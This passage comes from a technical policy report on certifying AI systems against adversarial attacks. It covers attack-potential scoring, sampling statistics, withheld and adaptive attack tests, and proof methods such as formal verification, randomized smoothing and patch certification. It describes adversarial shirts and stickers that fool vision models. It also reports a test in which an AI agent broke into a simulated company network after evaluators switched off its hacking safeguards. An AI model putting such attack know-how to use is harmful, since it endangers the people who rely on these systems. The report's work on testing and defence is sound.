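AESIA gives much more technical advice, but a large part of it is lists of controls. For attacks that aim at a particular wrong answer, it recommends adding known adversarial examples to the training set. It also recommends defensive distillation, a training method that smooths a model's outputs. Carlini and Wagner had broken that defence by 2017 with attacks designed against it. A provider could apply both controls, document them as AESIA advises, and still have a system that a shirt with a new adversarial pattern can fool.

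In AESIA's example of a system that decides on public aid, a red team builds automated tests that replicate known attacks and run after every change to the model. These tests are good at catching old weaknesses that have returned, but on their own they test only fixed attacks.

In other parts of the guideline, AESIA advises providers to review periodically whether their controls work and to have a red team attack the model with different levels of knowledge about it. It also suggests that audits simulate attacks to find undocumented defects. A reviewer can combine these recommendations into a proper adaptive test, but a provider can follow most of the guideline without running one. AESIA's guideline calls for more evidence than ETSI's document, which has firmer obligations.

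### Which products the Act reaches, and when

Providers don't yet have to comply with Article 15. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as certain systems in employment. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, confirms this date in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* and says the remaining rules will apply in 2028. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, gives the date for AI embedded in products as 2 August 2028. If prEN 18282 appears on schedule, providers of stand-alone systems will have less than eleven months to apply it before the rules take effect.

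The Act still applies directly to medical devices, alongside the device regulations and their guidance. But Article 2(13), which the amendment added and Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, lets the Commission limit requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission must adopt the necessary acts by 2 August 2027. It would have trouble justifying such a limit for adversarial examples, because the device regulations don't mention them. If it limited the requirements anyway, the maker of the scan reader would lose the clearest legal reason to test for adversarial examples.

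Lawmakers moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, according to an explanatory memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. The high-risk requirements will now apply to machines through the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to add them to that regulation through acts that should apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act, according to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). If prEN 18282 contains a weak attack test, manufacturers could therefore use that test for machines too.

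The warehouse truck may fall outside the high-risk rules if its network is not a safety component. The European Union narrowed that term in 2026, and it now covers only components whose purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A network that brakes for workers clearly has that purpose. A network that only steers the truck, while a laser scanner prevents collisions, may count as mere automation. The narrower definition encourages the safer design, but it also gives providers a reason to describe a protective function as a convenience. A reviewer should therefore check what happens to people when the network is wrong.

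Civil aviation and road vehicles were in Section B from the start, so Article 15 doesn't bind the maker of the runway camera directly. Instead, Article 108 amended the EU's civil aviation regulation to require the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA's proposed specifications are part of that work. Because the requirements need only be taken into account, the drafters can adapt them to aviation. They could specify the adaptive test that Article 15 leaves out, or they could repeat the word "appropriate" and leave each applicant to negotiate its meaning.

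## Setting a test standard: attacker effort, fresh attacks and sample size

Most of the rules for aircraft, medical devices, vehicles and high-risk AI leave applicants to design their own attack tests. Even the minimum tests in the FDA's draft guidance on AI don't include an adaptive attack. The company with the attendance system could therefore submit only a fixed-attack test. A test standard can rule this out by specifying six things:

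- **Access:** whether testers get the model's weights, a copy they can query, or only the finished product.
- **Budget:** how much time, skill, computing power and equipment they may use.
- **Withheld attacks:** which attacks the developer must not see before the test.
- **Independence:** who chooses and runs the attacks.
- **Stopping rule:** when testers may stop, fixed before they start.
- **Reporting:** a success rate for each attack class, with the worst one deciding the result.

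Two existing schemes provide much of what a test standard needs. Evaluators use the Common Criteria to rate an attacker's effort. Under ISO/IEC 30107-3, a standard for testing biometric systems against fake fingers and faces, testers report errors by type of attack.

### Rating the attacker

Under the evaluation manual of the Common Criteria (2022), evaluators add up points for the effort an attack takes, and the total is called the attack potential. The applicant chooses one of five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The product fails if the evaluators find a successful attack whose total is too low for that level.

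| Level | The product must resist attackers rated | A successful attack must need at least |
|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 | Basic | 10 points |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Enhanced-Basic | 14 points |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Moderate | 20 points |
| AVA_VAN.5 | High | 25 points |

The Common Criteria use "residual vulnerability" for a known weakness that only an attacker stronger than the certified level can exploit. A weakness that takes a 21-point attack to exploit would be residual at AVA_VAN.4 but would make the product fail AVA_VAN.5. The ordinary meaning of the term also covers weaknesses that are easy to exploit.

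The levels also differ in how much the evaluators see and how widely they search. ETSI's *Cyber Security (CYBER); Methods and Protocols for Security* (2025) lists the evidence for each. At AVA_VAN.1, evaluators get the product, its security claims, the user guidance and public information. AVA_VAN.2 adds design documents, AVA_VAN.3 adds part of the implementation, and the top two levels provide all of it, which for a neural network should include the weights. The search has to cover conference papers and university theses only from AVA_VAN.3 upwards. Researchers publish many adversarial attacks there, so the two lowest levels are a poor choice for a machine-learning model.

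This example uses the same points as the road-sign sticker rating. Suppose an expert needs 300 GPU-days of training to design a shirt that fools the attendance system, about as much as the retraining that produced the larger-ring attacker against KataGo. The expert could use one GPU for 300 days or, if the work divides evenly, a hundred GPUs for three days.

| Factor | Possible points | One processor | A hundred processors |
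|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (up to a day) to 19 (over six months) | 19 | 1 |
| Expertise | 0 (layperson) to 8 (experts in several fields) | Expert: 6 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (closely guarded) | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Access | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made kinds) | Standard: 0 | Specialised: 4 |
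| Total | | 26 | 12 |

The attack scores 26 points with one processor, and the product can still pass AVA_VAN.5, but the same attack scores 12 with a hundred processors, and the product fails AVA_VAN.3. The manual tells evaluators to consider the lower-scoring combination when one resource can replace another, so 12 is the better rating, but an applicant could easily argue for 26. A standard for AI should therefore state computing power as a separate amount, in GPU-days or money, instead of dividing it between time and equipment. The manual allows for this, since it describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and says they may need adjusting to the technology.

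The manual's worked example is an attacker guessing a PIN at an unsupervised terminal. Users must choose at least four digits, without repeats or simple runs such as 4-5-6-7, so in the worst case there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 − 14 = 5,026 possible PINs. The terminal locks after too many failures, which limits the attacker to about 60 guesses an hour. Finding the PIN takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. A layperson can do this with ordinary equipment and no inside knowledge, so the attack scores 1 point and the product fails every level.

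Each guess at the PIN has only a 1 in 5,026 chance of succeeding, while the adversarial shirt works one time in twenty. The PIN still fails because the attacker can keep guessing. A standard for AI should likewise rate the effort needed for one success, including the failed tries. The manual's basic scoring doesn't account for attacks that depend on luck, although evaluators may use luck to justify a different rating.

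The manual gives one combined score for finding an attack and carrying it out. The equivalent table for smart cards scores the two separately, according to GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices. Separate scores suit adversarial patterns better because these patterns, like the road-sign sticker, are much easier to copy than to design. GlobalPlatform also notes that evaluators hardly consider attacks with several parts, so they could miss an attack in which an employee combines a printed shirt with a particular standing position.

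Certificates based on these levels guarantee less protection than their names suggest. In ETSI's mapping to the EU Cybersecurity Act, a "high" rating begins at AVA_VAN.3, where a product can pass even if an attack rated at 14 points works. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) lets evaluators class attacks beyond the certified level as residual without testing whether they would work. A buyer who expects stronger attackers has to ask for a higher level, because the certificate doesn't measure what those attackers could do.

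### The worst type of attack

ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), groups fakes by how they are made. Fake fingerprints made from the same material by the same method count as one type, even if they copy different fingers. For each type, testers report the share of fakes that the system accepts as genuine. They also report the figure for the most successful type at a given attack potential.

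The standard explains why with an example of two systems, each facing ten types of fake with 100 presentations of each type.

| | Misses on each of nine types | Misses on the tenth type | Average | Worst type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 0% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Second system | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The first system has the better average, but an attacker who learns of the tenth type can defeat it every time. The second system is safer unless something prevents attackers from using the tenth type. Targeted training tends to produce systems like the first.

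A large American test had similarly uneven results. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE)*, Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images and videos of attempts to fool face recognition. For each type of impersonation attempt in still images, they reported the lowest miss rate that any algorithm achieved when it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine faces. These rates ranged from 0% for silicone masks to 13% for a type they did not name. A hypothetical product that matched the best algorithm on every type would miss 2.4% of all the images, and this overall figure would not show the 13% miss rate on the unnamed type. Results were much worse for people trying to avoid recognition, with the best algorithm missing 62% of attempts of that same type.

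Reporting results by attack class can still hide a weakness if the classes are too broad. Ngan and colleagues tested the algorithms on pictures of people holding up a photograph or a tablet, then on the same pictures cropped to remove the frame and hands. Cropping raised the lowest miss rate in the evasion test from 0.9% to 6%. A single class for all photographs would have hidden this difference. The testers, not the applicant, should therefore define the attack classes, and they should split a class if success rates within it differ widely.

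### What 300 failed attacks establish

Suppose testers pick *n* adversarial shirts at random from some population of shirts, and none of them fools the attendance system. If a fraction *p* of the population works and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

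The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is about 2.996. After 300 failures and no successes, the testers can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the shirts in that population work. A single success would raise the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6%, so testers must not discard a success as a fluke. Very low rates are impractical to establish, since a bound of one in a million requires three million failed attacks.

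The number of trials can also be misleading. If the testers have only ten designs and photograph each one 30 times, they have 300 trials but perhaps only ten independent ones, because a design that fails once may always fail. The bound on the share of designs that work is then 26%, not 1%. If the testers spread 300 different designs evenly over ten attack classes, each class has 30 designs and a bound of about 10%. To get a 1% bound for every class, they need 3,000 designs.

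Repeating the whole test undermines the bound as well. A model that fails on exactly 1% of attacks has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 of them without an error. If its developer can submit trivially different versions 20 times, each to a fresh sample, the chance that at least one version passes is

$$1-(1-0.99^{300})^{20}\approx 63\%$$

The standard should therefore limit resubmissions and require the applicant to report every attempt.

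None of these bounds extends to other populations, so a result for shirts does not cover hats. ISO/IEC point out that someone could define tens of thousands of types of fake fingerprint from current materials alone. Even a test with hundreds of thousands of presentations would not give error rates that hold for the next set of materials.

### Attackers who learn from failure

The bound also assumes that the attacker picks at random, as the testers did. Suppose ten of 10,000 possible shirt patterns always work and the rest never do. A random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of containing none of the ten. The testers would then report a success rate of at most 1%, which is correct, since the true rate is 0.1%.

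An attacker with a copy of the model can do much better than that. The model's confidence in each answer indicates which patterns came closest to working. As an idealised case, suppose each failure lets the attacker rule out half of the remaining patterns without losing any that work. After ten failures, about ten patterns are left:

$$\frac{10{,}000}{2^{10}}\approx 10$$

Nearly all of them work, so the eleventh try will almost certainly succeed. If *p*ᵢ is the chance of success on try *i*, given the failures before it, the chance that *k* tries all fail is

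$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-p_i)$$

The probability that all *k* attempts fail equals (1 − *p*)ᵏ only if every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*. When the attacker learns between attempts, the chance of success on attempt *i*, *p*ᵢ, can start near zero and end near one, so early failures don't limit how high it can later rise. In Go, retraining one attacker raised its win rate from 0% to 92%.

Testers can still use the formula if they treat a complete search as one trial. If five independent searches, each with the full budget, all fail to find a working attack, the upper bound on the chance that another such search would succeed is 45%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 failed searches. Few applicants could pay for that many, so a handful of failed searches should count as limited evidence.

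A standard therefore needs both a large sample of attacks, to measure a success rate for each class, and several adaptive searches for worse attacks. Any attack the searches find within the budget should count against the product, as in the Common Criteria, even if the sampled rate is low. ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020) already combines both kinds of test for fake fingers and faces. It has clauses on minimum test sizes and maximum error rates for functional tests, and a separate part on penetration testing with variations of the fakes, which it rates by attack potential.

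### Withheld attacks, independent testers and stopping

Ngan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) show how to withhold attacks fairly. Every type of fake in their test was already public, so developers could prepare for it, but NIST did not say which types it would use. It kept the images on its own computers and accepted at most two algorithms from each developer. Afterwards it named only the types that several developers could already detect well.

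But a withheld attack may not be adaptive. NIST collected its images in advance and tested every algorithm on the same ones, so nobody redesigned a fake to defeat a particular product. The result shows whether an algorithm's protection extends beyond its developer's own examples, but the adaptive searches are still necessary to find out what would happen if someone studied that algorithm for a month.

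Testers should be independent because a developer tends to look for failures in the places it has already fixed. They also need to be skilled at attacking. ISO/IEC warn that a tester's knowledge and experience can change success rates dramatically, and under the Common Criteria the evaluation authority is responsible for monitoring evaluators' expertise. The developer should give the testers its list of training attacks so that they can leave those attacks out of the withheld sample and use them as starting points for the adaptive searches.

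The stopping rule should differ between sampling attacks and searching for new ones. For the sample, testers can fix the number of attacks in advance, and may also stop once enough have succeeded to fail the product. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) offers a more flexible tool, optstop, which continues an evaluation where results are uncertain and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves effort when measuring a success rate but would be risky in a search for new attacks, because a long series of failures looks stable until an attack succeeds, as happened in Go.

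Testers should stop searching only when they find a working attack or use up the budget. The European standard *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022) estimates the workload for each task and defines the skill levels that evaluators need. An applicant then knows the price beforehand, and a laboratory can't stop early because its first attempts found no working attack.

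### Two documents on testing neural networks

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2 (2023) explains how to use formal methods, which prove properties of a network mathematically and help define what robustness means for a given range of inputs. But the series covers the network's response to changed inputs, not an attacker's effort, so a developer could follow both parts without anyone trying to defeat the retrained model.

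ETSI's 2024 report on security testing of AI, TR 104 066, comes closer. It sorts attacks by whether the tester has full knowledge of the model or none, which partly covers the first demand, access. Its catalogue includes attacks that use gradients and attacks that don't, so it can help a tester avoid being misled by gradient masking. The catalogue also covers small pixel changes and geometric changes such as rotations.

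The report is weaker on the other demands. It covers the design, execution and evaluation of tests but leaves out planning and control, where a standard would normally deal with budgets and independence. It also excludes tests of the model together with the rest of the product, which for the attendance system would include the supervisor who compares the records with the staff rota.

ETSI's measures of progress concern the network rather than the attacker. One of them, neuron coverage, measures how much of the network the test inputs have activated. High coverage may show that the inputs were varied, but an attacker needs only one input that works. "There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks", a 2019 paper by Dong and colleagues, is in ETSI's reference list. ETSI also proposes criteria for stopping, including the Lipschitz constant, which limits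 how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. A laboratory could use these measures to guide a search, but they can't replace a fixed amount of effort by skilled attackers.

### Attacker budgets that go out of date

A budget that represents a strong attacker today may represent a weak one before the certificate expires. ETSI's 2025 specification warns that a product that can resist an attacker rated High when it goes on sale may later resist only one rated Basic, because people refine and share attacks. AI agents could speed this up by doing work that used to require an expert.

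The clearest recent evidence concerns network intrusion rather than attacks on machine-learning models. On 1 December 2026 AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, for which it asked AI models to break into a simulated company network whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

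On the Common Criteria's scale, five hours of work scores 0 points for time, and expertise also scores 0 if the person running the agent needs no special skill. Six months by an expert would have scored 23 for the two factors combined. Ordinary users can't switch off a commercial model's safeguards, but they can download other models whose weights are public. In 2025 those models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones on AISI's cyber tests. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, but cautions that this does not predict whether public models will match the most recent jumps.

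The trend also matters for the life of a certificate. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate from February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model can complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, had been 8 months, and newer models have since beaten the projections. A carmaker's cybersecurity management certificate can last three years. At 4.7 months per doubling, the tasks would become about 200 times longer in that time:

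$$2^{36/4.7}\approx 200$$

Nobody knows whether the trend will continue that long, or how far it applies to adversarial patterns. Much of designing a pattern is programming, which agents do well, but the attacker still has to pay for the model training, print the shirt and try it in front of a real camera. The cost of attacking a chatbot with text could fall much faster, since an agent can do all the work itself.

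A standard can allow for this in three ways. It can date each budget and name the AI tools the testers used. It can require testers to use the best agents an attacker could obtain at the time. It can also set a margin, for example by requiring a product to withstand 25-point attacks at approval if it must still withstand 20-point attacks when its certificate expires. The margin is a guess, so the authority should repeat the searches at fixed intervals and whenever a much more capable agent becomes available.

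### Cost, leaks and repeatability

Applicants will object to the cost of these requirements, which the authority can limit by matching the effort to the possible harm, as the five AVA_VAN levels allow. It can ask for far fewer searches on an attendance system than on a landing system. The sampling test is also often inexpensive for a vulnerable product. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time and the standard allows no successes, the testers will need 20 tries on average to fail the product. Only products that keep passing need the full 3,000 attacks.

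AI agents reduce the cost of testing too. Sixty searches at $50 each would cost $3,000, although $50 was the price of AISI's quickest run, and an attack on a camera also needs physical trials. Sixty runs of one agent may all miss the same weakness, so the 5% bound would apply only to searches by that agent, not to those by a person or a different model. Human testers are therefore still worth paying for. The group that Nasr and colleagues recruited found attacks that the study's automated search had missed.

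Leaks are harder to prevent. A developer that fails the test needs to know why, and once the testers explain, it can train on the attack. That attack then belongs in the fixed-attack test, and the testers need a new one for the withheld sample. They should keep attacks in reserve and withhold the exact designs even when they disclose the class. To check for a leak, they can compare the success rates of old withheld attacks and new ones of the same class and similar difficulty. If the old attacks rarely work and the new ones often do, the developer has probably trained on the old set, by accident or on purpose.

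Secrecy also makes results harder to challenge. An applicant should be able to see the evidence of a successful attack on its product, even if the public can't. ISO/IEC 30107-3 lets laboratories remove sensitive details from the reports they distribute widely.

The remaining objection is that two laboratories may get different results. ISO/IEC acknowledge this for biometric tests, and small changes in hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. It would be a serious problem if a product could pass just because its laboratory was less skilled. But a successful attack is usually easy to check, even if the search that found it is hard to repeat. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators who find an attack are expected to write step-by-step instructions that work on another copy of the product. A second laboratory can follow them and measure the success rate itself.

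Laboratories can't easily reproduce a failure to find an attack. If one laboratory finds a working attack within the budget and another doesn't, the authority should rely on the first result and not average the two. For products that could cause serious harm, the authority can hire two teams that do not share their methods. An applicant will then sometimes fail because one team was unusually good, but real attackers may be just as good.

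## What mathematical robustness proofs can add

When testers fail to find an attack, a better team may still find one. A robustness proof removes that doubt for a stated set of inputs, because it covers every attack in the set, adaptive or not. The proof is useful only if the set includes the attack the reviewer is worried about, and it usually doesn't include the printed patterns on jackets, shirts and grass.

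### Bounding the output over a whole region

Formal verification calculates limits on a network's output that hold for every input in a region. Researchers often test it on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that advises the aircraft to turn left, turn right or carry on. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older avionics. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), an alternative design replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need about 3 megabytes in total. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, and scores five possible advisories.

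An engineer might want to prove that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The work has four steps:

1. Write the situation as a range for each of the five inputs.
2. Carry the ranges through the network layer by layer, to get a range that contains every value each neuron can take.
3. Check whether the ranges of the final scores rule out the forbidden advice.
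4. If the ranges are too wide to tell, split the region and repeat, while also searching for an input that breaks the rule.

A tiny network shows why splitting helps. It has one input and adds two neurons:

$$y=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x),\qquad -1\le x\le 1$$

Suppose the engineer wants to prove that *y* stays below 1.5. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so the first calculation shows only that their sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose because the two neurons can't both reach 1 at once. If the engineer splits the region at *x* = 0, one neuron is always zero in each half, so two short calculations prove that *y* can't exceed 1 for any of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

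Large networks can need an enormous number of splits. When *Reluplex* (2017) applied an early method of this kind to ACAS Xu, some proofs took days and others never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools have since answered all 186 standard ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47.

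### What the tools can prove in 2026

The table gives results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, on five of the competition's benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
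| Road-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers trained to make proofs easier, with difficult questions | Not stated | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that formal verification becomes intractable above a few thousand neurons. The VGG16 result shows that this is not a general limit, though it covers only 18 verification questions, some of which let the attacker change just one pixel. No tool proved anything about the road-sign networks, which are about a hundred times smaller than VGG16. Size therefore matters less than how the developer trained the network and how large a region the proof has to cover.

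Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for small colour photographs in which an attacker may shift every value by up to 2 steps out of 255. One network classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly and was proved robust on 66.0%. When the attacker could shift values by up to 8 steps, the figures for a network of the same design were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across all six networks in that benchmark, about 5% of verification questions were still undecided after 1,000 seconds. An applicant should include undecided inputs in the total and count them as unproved.

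The tools make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, on a benchmark designed to catch such errors. On another benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 cases, while the winner reported 123. The winner's developers, who proposed this benchmark, warn that it may not expose false proofs. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, although its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

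A reviewer can reduce the risk by asking for the same result from two independently written tools. It is better for the tool to write out its proof so that a small separate program can check it, and the organisers want to require this eventually. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes another approach, in which the program that issues the guarantees has itself been formally verified.

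### Voting on noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gets its guarantee from a vote, without analyzing the network's internals. The system adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to every value in the image, classifies the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It returns the most common answer. The developer uses the counts to calculate *p*<sub>A</sub>, a lower bound on the probability that the network gives this answer for a noisy copy.

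Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can then change the image without changing the winner. In the two-class form, which lumps all the other labels together, the radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the individual values.

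An attacker who changes the image by *δ* shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by *δ*. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would suffer most from this, and it is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. The probability of its top answer falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right)$$

"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" proves a guarantee for a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that a base classifier predicts most often when Gaussian noise is added to the input. Suppose the base classifier predicts class A with probability *p*<sub>A</sub> under this noise, where *p*<sub>A</sub> is above one half. The paper derives a radius *R* from *p*<sub>A</sub> and the noise level. If an attacker shifts the input by a Euclidean distance *δ*, the probability of A falls most when the base classifier is linear. Even then,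 it stays above one half as long as *δ* is smaller than *R*, so the smoothed classifier still returns A. The paper also proves that *p*<sub>A</sub> alone can't support a guarantee beyond *R*.

Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and *p*<sub>A</sub> is 0.99, for a 224 × 224 colour image whose values run from 0 to 1. The radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values, each can move by

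$$\frac{1.16}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx 0.003$$

This is less than one brightness step out of 255. A 50 × 50 patch has 7,500 values, and if the attacker changes each by 0.5, the size of the change is

$$0.5\times\sqrt{7{,}500}\approx 43$$

The patch is about 37 times too large for the guarantee to cover. If each value in a pixel changes by 0.5, the guarantee covers one altered pixel but not two. More noise would not solve the problem, because covering the patch would take a radius of 43 and therefore a *σ* of about 19, which would obscure an image with values between 0 and 1.

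The guarantee also has a confidence level, because the developer estimates *p*<sub>A</sub> from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and 99.9% confidence. At that level, if a developer runs the calculation on 10,000 images, up to ten of the guarantees could be false on average. The number of copies also limits the radius: even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, *R* can't exceed about 3.8*σ*, or 1.9 in this example.

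Calculating the radius took 110 seconds per photograph on 2019 hardware, while a vote without the radius, using 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds. The product has to run this vote in service because the guarantee applies to the voting system, not to the network inside it. Accuracy also falls. With *σ* at 0.5, the 2019 system classified 57% of photographs correctly and had a guarantee of radius 1 for 37%. An attacker can also make the vote so close that the system abstains, and the product needs a safe response when that happens.

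### Proofs made for patches

For stickers and printed patterns, a developer needs a proof that holds for any change confined to a patch of limited size. *PatchCleanser* (2021) provides one for image classifiers. The developer chooses a set of square masks so that at least one completely covers the patch, wherever the attacker puts it. The system classifies the image under each mask. If the answers disagree, it looks for a first mask whose answer stays the same whichever second mask is added.

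To prove that a clean image is safe, the developer checks that the model answers correctly under every mask and every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, one of the masks hides it completely. The masked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the model answers correctly, and adding a second mask doesn't change the answer. If the model answers wrongly under some other mask, adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct answer, so the system rejects the wrong one. The system therefore returns the right label, whatever the patch looks like.

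Saxena, Verma and colleagues applied this method to German road signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026). The patch could cover 2.4% of the image, and there were 36 masks, which made 666 single masks and pairs to check. With an ordinary network, the proof worked for only 4.8% of the signs. A mask over the centre of a speed limit sign hides the digits, so signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same.

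Saxena and colleagues then trained the network on signs with the same masks over them, which raised the share with a correct, proved answer to 60.0%. Like targeted training, this prepares the network for a particular problem, but the training data contain no stickers, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which stickers the developer knew about. However, the new network with the defence made errors on 6.3% of clean signs, compared with 0.8% for the ordinary network without it. They tested 2,000 images, trained each network once and used only digital patches, so the results don't include the effects of a real camera.

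In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of checks by using a single round of masks, and report proof rates up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's on standard photographs. Their guarantee still assumes that the developer knows the size of the patch. Other methods guarantee only a warning when a patch is present, which is easier, but *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that they often need a fallback. These methods could suit a landing system that can withdraw its guidance, as long as it doesn't do so too often.

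An operator also can't use a proof rate from the laboratory to tell which answers to trust in service. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) proved in *MRCert* that existing masking methods can't confirm the answer for an image that already contains an effective patch, even if the clean version had a proof. Their own method can, and it reached 35.1% on standard photographs with patches 16 pixels wide. Until such rates improve, the 60% for road signs describes only the test set and can't be used to decide whether a car's reading of a particular sign is reliable.

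### What a proof leaves out

The first gap is that a proof doesn't cover attacks outside its region. The road-sign proof covers one square patch of limited size, but not two stickers on opposite edges or a completely fake sign. The size limit suits road signs fairly well, because a sticker covers the same share of a sign at any distance. But a sheet on the grass covers about four times as many pixels each time the aircraft halves its distance, so it can exceed the limit during a single approach.

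A proof can also establish the wrong property. The ten standard properties of ACAS Xu each concern a single advisory, and even a network that satisfied them all could give a series of individually reasonable advisories that ends in a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) studied the network together with the motion of the aircraft and found it unsafe. False data cause a similar problem. If an attacker makes a nonexistent aircraft appear, as the known flaw in TCAS II allows, a fully verified network will work as specified and advise a maneuver to avoid it.

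Formal verification covers every scenario included in the engineer's mathematical description of the system. If the description leaves out a scanner fault, the proof doesn't cover that fault. *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (2026), which argues for formal verification of software used as a medical device, therefore overstates its case when it says the method covers every possible scenario and leaves nothing to chance. Its comparison with testing is fair, since most manufacturers test only a sample of scenarios.

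The software in the product may also differ from the network in the proof. Many verification tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and two computers may round differently. Ladner and colleagues had to fix the software version and processor type because a result near the boundary could otherwise change. Compressing the network to fit a car's computer changes it much more than rounding does. The applicant should run the proof on the final version, include the rounding and any image processing, and repeat it after every retraining.

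### Work in aviation and medicine

Two studies from 2026 come close to using such proofs for approval, although both are research, not applications to an authority. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, from the German Aerospace Center, uses open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X. A neural network reproduces at least 97% of the original advice table, and a smaller table stores the correct advice wherever the network is wrong. The researchers match this design to EASA's objectives for machine learning.

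Their guarantee comes from checking every point on a grid, so it does not cover inputs between the points unless the system rounds them to the grid. An earlier version used formal verification to cover continuous regions. It divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and stored the table's advice for each box where the tools could not confirm the network's answer. A later study built a complete assurance argument for that version, following the framework of the SAE and EUROCAE committee. This is probably the best example for an applicant to follow, because a failed proof leads directly to a safeguard.

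In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) verified a neural network that sets antibiotic doses. They proved a property of the network which implies that automated dosing never takes the drug above its upper limit, however long the treatment lasts. The network learned from synthetic data, and the guarantee must rely on a description of how each patient's body handles the drug. A regulator would want evidence that this description is accurate before giving the proof much weight.

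### When to ask for a proof

A reviewer should ask for a proof when the network is small and its inputs are a few quantities with physical meaning, such as distances, speeds or drug levels. Engineers can then write down the dangerous region, and current tools often produce a result within minutes. Test results alone would be weak evidence for such a network, because testing can't show the absence of errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that even DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, includes this caveat.

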